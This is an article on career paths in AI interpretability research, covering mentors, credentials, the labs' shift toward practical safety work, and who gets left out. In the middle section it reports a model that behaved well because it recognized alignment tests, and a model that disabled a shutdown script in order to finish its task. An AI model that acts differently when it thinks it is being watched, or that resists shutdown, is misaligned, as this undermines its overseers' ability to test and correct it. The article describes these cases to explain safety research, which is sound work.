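Mentors also influence who enters the field, because they help choose the fellows. A mentor who was once a fellow knows what a beginner can achieve in 12 weeks. But mentors are likely to prefer applicants who share their interests, and over several cohorts this could fill the field with people who think alike. With 100 mentors at MATS in summer 2026, no single mentor has much influence on AI safety as a whole. Interpretability has fewer mentors, so the risk is greater there.

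### Credentials other than a PhD

People could succeed in interpretability without a PhD long before the new organizations existed. Chris Olah, whom Nanda calls the field's de facto founder, worked at Google Brain and OpenAI without an undergraduate degree before moving to Anthropic. Nanda was running Google DeepMind's interpretability team at 26, about four years into his career and without a PhD.

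Doctorates are common among the alumni who founded new organizations. The exceptions are Hoogland, who has a master's degree, and Bloom, a former data scientist. Pearce and Heimersheim, two of the few alumni these organizations are known to have hired, both had PhDs.

Goodfire accepts equivalent experience in place of a PhD, and Anthropic and OpenAI are similarly flexible. But that experience is hard for a 23-year-old to get, and Goodfire's later fellowship, unlike its first, was not meant for beginners.

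A training program can help someone without a doctorate quickly produce evidence of research ability. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that weekly supervision was often enough for a newcomer to write a paper for a top conference within three or four months. He thinks newcomers need to be fluent in linear algebra and know the basics of probability, information theory and optimization, but don't need the mathematics degree that some mathematically inclined people have told him they should get first. That advice suits his own experimental research better than Simplex's or Timaeus's, where a new idea may depend on much more advanced mathematics.

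### How practical uses change the skills wanted

In December 2025 Nanda, Lewis Smith and six co-authors explained Google DeepMind's change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The six include Conmy; Bilal Chughtai, who was at Apollo in January 2025; and Callum McDougall, who wrote ARENA's coding tutorials.

The team now starts from a safety goal, such as making sure that a model cannot tell when someone is testing it. It then chooses a measurable task on today's models that would count as progress toward that goal, and tries the simplest methods first. In his talk on the change, Nanda said that his team had learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was improving sparse autoencoders by general measures of quality. It learned more once it asked what the autoencoders could do. They were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods worked better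 when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect.

Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of the company's alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognizing them. The researchers counteracted this without having to reverse-engineer the model. They compared its activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user, then subtracted the difference. The model then behaved less as if it were in a test, and its rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%.

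In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. The Google DeepMind team investigated this without needing access to the model's internal computations. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model complied every time.

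Both cases favor researchers who can design a fair experiment and notice when a simple explanation is enough over those whose main skill is inventing elaborate methods. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working, and drops it if there is no sign of progress. It considers open-ended exploration harder than a set task because exploration requires more research taste, the skill employers told MATS was hardest to find. It advises early-career researchers to choose a provisional task and change it as they learn.

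This approach can help newcomers, because simple methods need less computing power. But the Google DeepMind researchers are also wary of toy models and very small language models, whose quirks may not carry over to frontier systems. Simplex's four-layer transformer and the networks on which Apollo first tested parameter decomposition are examples of such models. They would still welcome a complicated method that proved useful on an important task, and give singular learning theory, the basis of Timaeus's work, as an example.

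One commenter objected that great discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would be good for. Nanda, Smith and their colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think it already draws more people to basic science than the value of that work justifies.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses more on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written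 reasoning. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including when they attacked real computer systems, and to explain the causes publicly.

These tasks require investigators who can reconstruct what a model was doing during an incident, and engineers who can run a detector on a model's activations while it works. Clear writing also matters if the public is to understand the findings. A fellow who has worked on deception probes, as Apollo's team did, may be better prepared than one who has only trained dictionaries on a small model. Anthropic still does basic science too. Lindsey says the team studies how models think and how training on one kind of example changes their behavior on others.

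With both labs concentrating on near-term uses, people who want to reverse-engineer whole networks may have to look elsewhere. Sharkey's group at Goodfire still works toward that goal, while Simplex and Resolution develop general theories. In late 2024, Apollo's leaders complained that most outside researchers followed the same directions as the labs, but that may no longer be true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides current research into six orientations, including pragmatic interpretability, ambitious interpretability and the developmental approach that Timaeus promoted. Applicants still have to find out which kind a particular team does.

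### Does interpretability attract too many people?

Nanda thinks a new AI safety researcher with no strong preference should probably choose a subject other than interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours that the field attracts a disproportionate share of newcomers, partly because its puzzles are so appealing. It also has better teaching materials than newer areas, and beginners can start with free computing resources. He would like more people to work on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model with bad aims, and on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. He also worried that few people seemed excited about directly making AI safe, for instance by finding ways to supervise very capable systems.

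This argument is about how to divide a limited number of people. Nanda still wants interpretability to grow, because he thinks far too few AI researchers work on any kind of safety. He also warns against treating people as interchangeable. He likes quick experimental results, for example, and doubts he would be as effective in another field.

Rob Wiblin, interviewing Nanda, doubted that someone could be very well suited to interpretability but not to control or model organisms, especially at 19 or 20. Nanda admitted that he had no experimental data. He thought the best newcomers were much better than the good ones, and that their strengths did not always transfer. Someone driven and flexible might succeed almost anywhere, while a gifted experimentalist might do well in interpretability or control but less well in much of machine learning. He advised trying several areas and applying widely,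 because people are bad at judging where they fit.

Wiblin's doubt seems reasonable for beginners. Nanda's evidence comes mainly from about 50 people he supervised, most of whom had chosen interpretability before he met them. At least one, Cody Rushing, later moved to Redwood Research to work full-time on control, which suggests some of the skills transfer. Nanda recommends learning some interpretability as technical training, even to people who are struggling to enter another field.

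New employers have not removed the limit on how fast the field can grow. Nanda pointed out that teams can hire and mentor only so many people at once, and the supervisors MATS interviewed were also short of time. An extra applicant to interpretability may therefore take another researcher's place rather than add to the total. A newer area might have more unfilled places, but the applicant might still not find a supervisor there, because employers across AI safety reported the same shortage of supervision.

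The changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic make the choice less important than it was in mid-2025. Nanda wants his team to work on any safety problem where its skills give it an advantage, even if the result no longer looks like interpretability. A newcomer who learns to examine activations and then investigates why a model deceived its users is already doing some of the work he considered neglected. His argument applies more strongly to someone planning another small improvement to a popular technique.

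### Who gets left out

Employers who rely on references from people they know give a large advantage to anyone who has worked with an established researcher. The many applicants MATS rejects miss both the training and the chance to earn a mentor's reference. An employer that considers only MATS fellows can't correct MATS's admissions mistakes.

Some barriers have little to do with ability. A fellow usually has to spend three months in Berkeley or London, which is hard for someone who has children, can't leave a job or can't easily get a visa. Nanda's 12-hour research task is a fairer way to select applicants than looking for famous universities on their résumés, but it still favors people with free time.

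Programs also bring in people whom employers might otherwise overlook. Nanda has met MATS participants ranging from undergraduates to professors, as well as software engineers and people from finance. PIBBSS reaches researchers from other fields who may know nobody in AI safety. The programs may therefore narrow the pool of candidates less by age or discipline than by where people can live and whom they get to know.

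Of MATS's recommendations, standard mentor evaluations would mostly help people who already have a mentor, such as fellows whose mentors write vague references, and could leave outsiders further behind. Four-week trials would do more for outsiders if employers opened them to people who had never been fellows. A shorter trial is also easier to fit around a job, especially if the trial is paid.

People can also get noticed without a program. Nanda advises beginners to replicate a paper that interests them, extend it, and treat an abandoned two-week project as practice. Lin entered the field by building Neuronpedia, but he was an experienced engineer and could cover some of its costs himself, which many beginners can't do.
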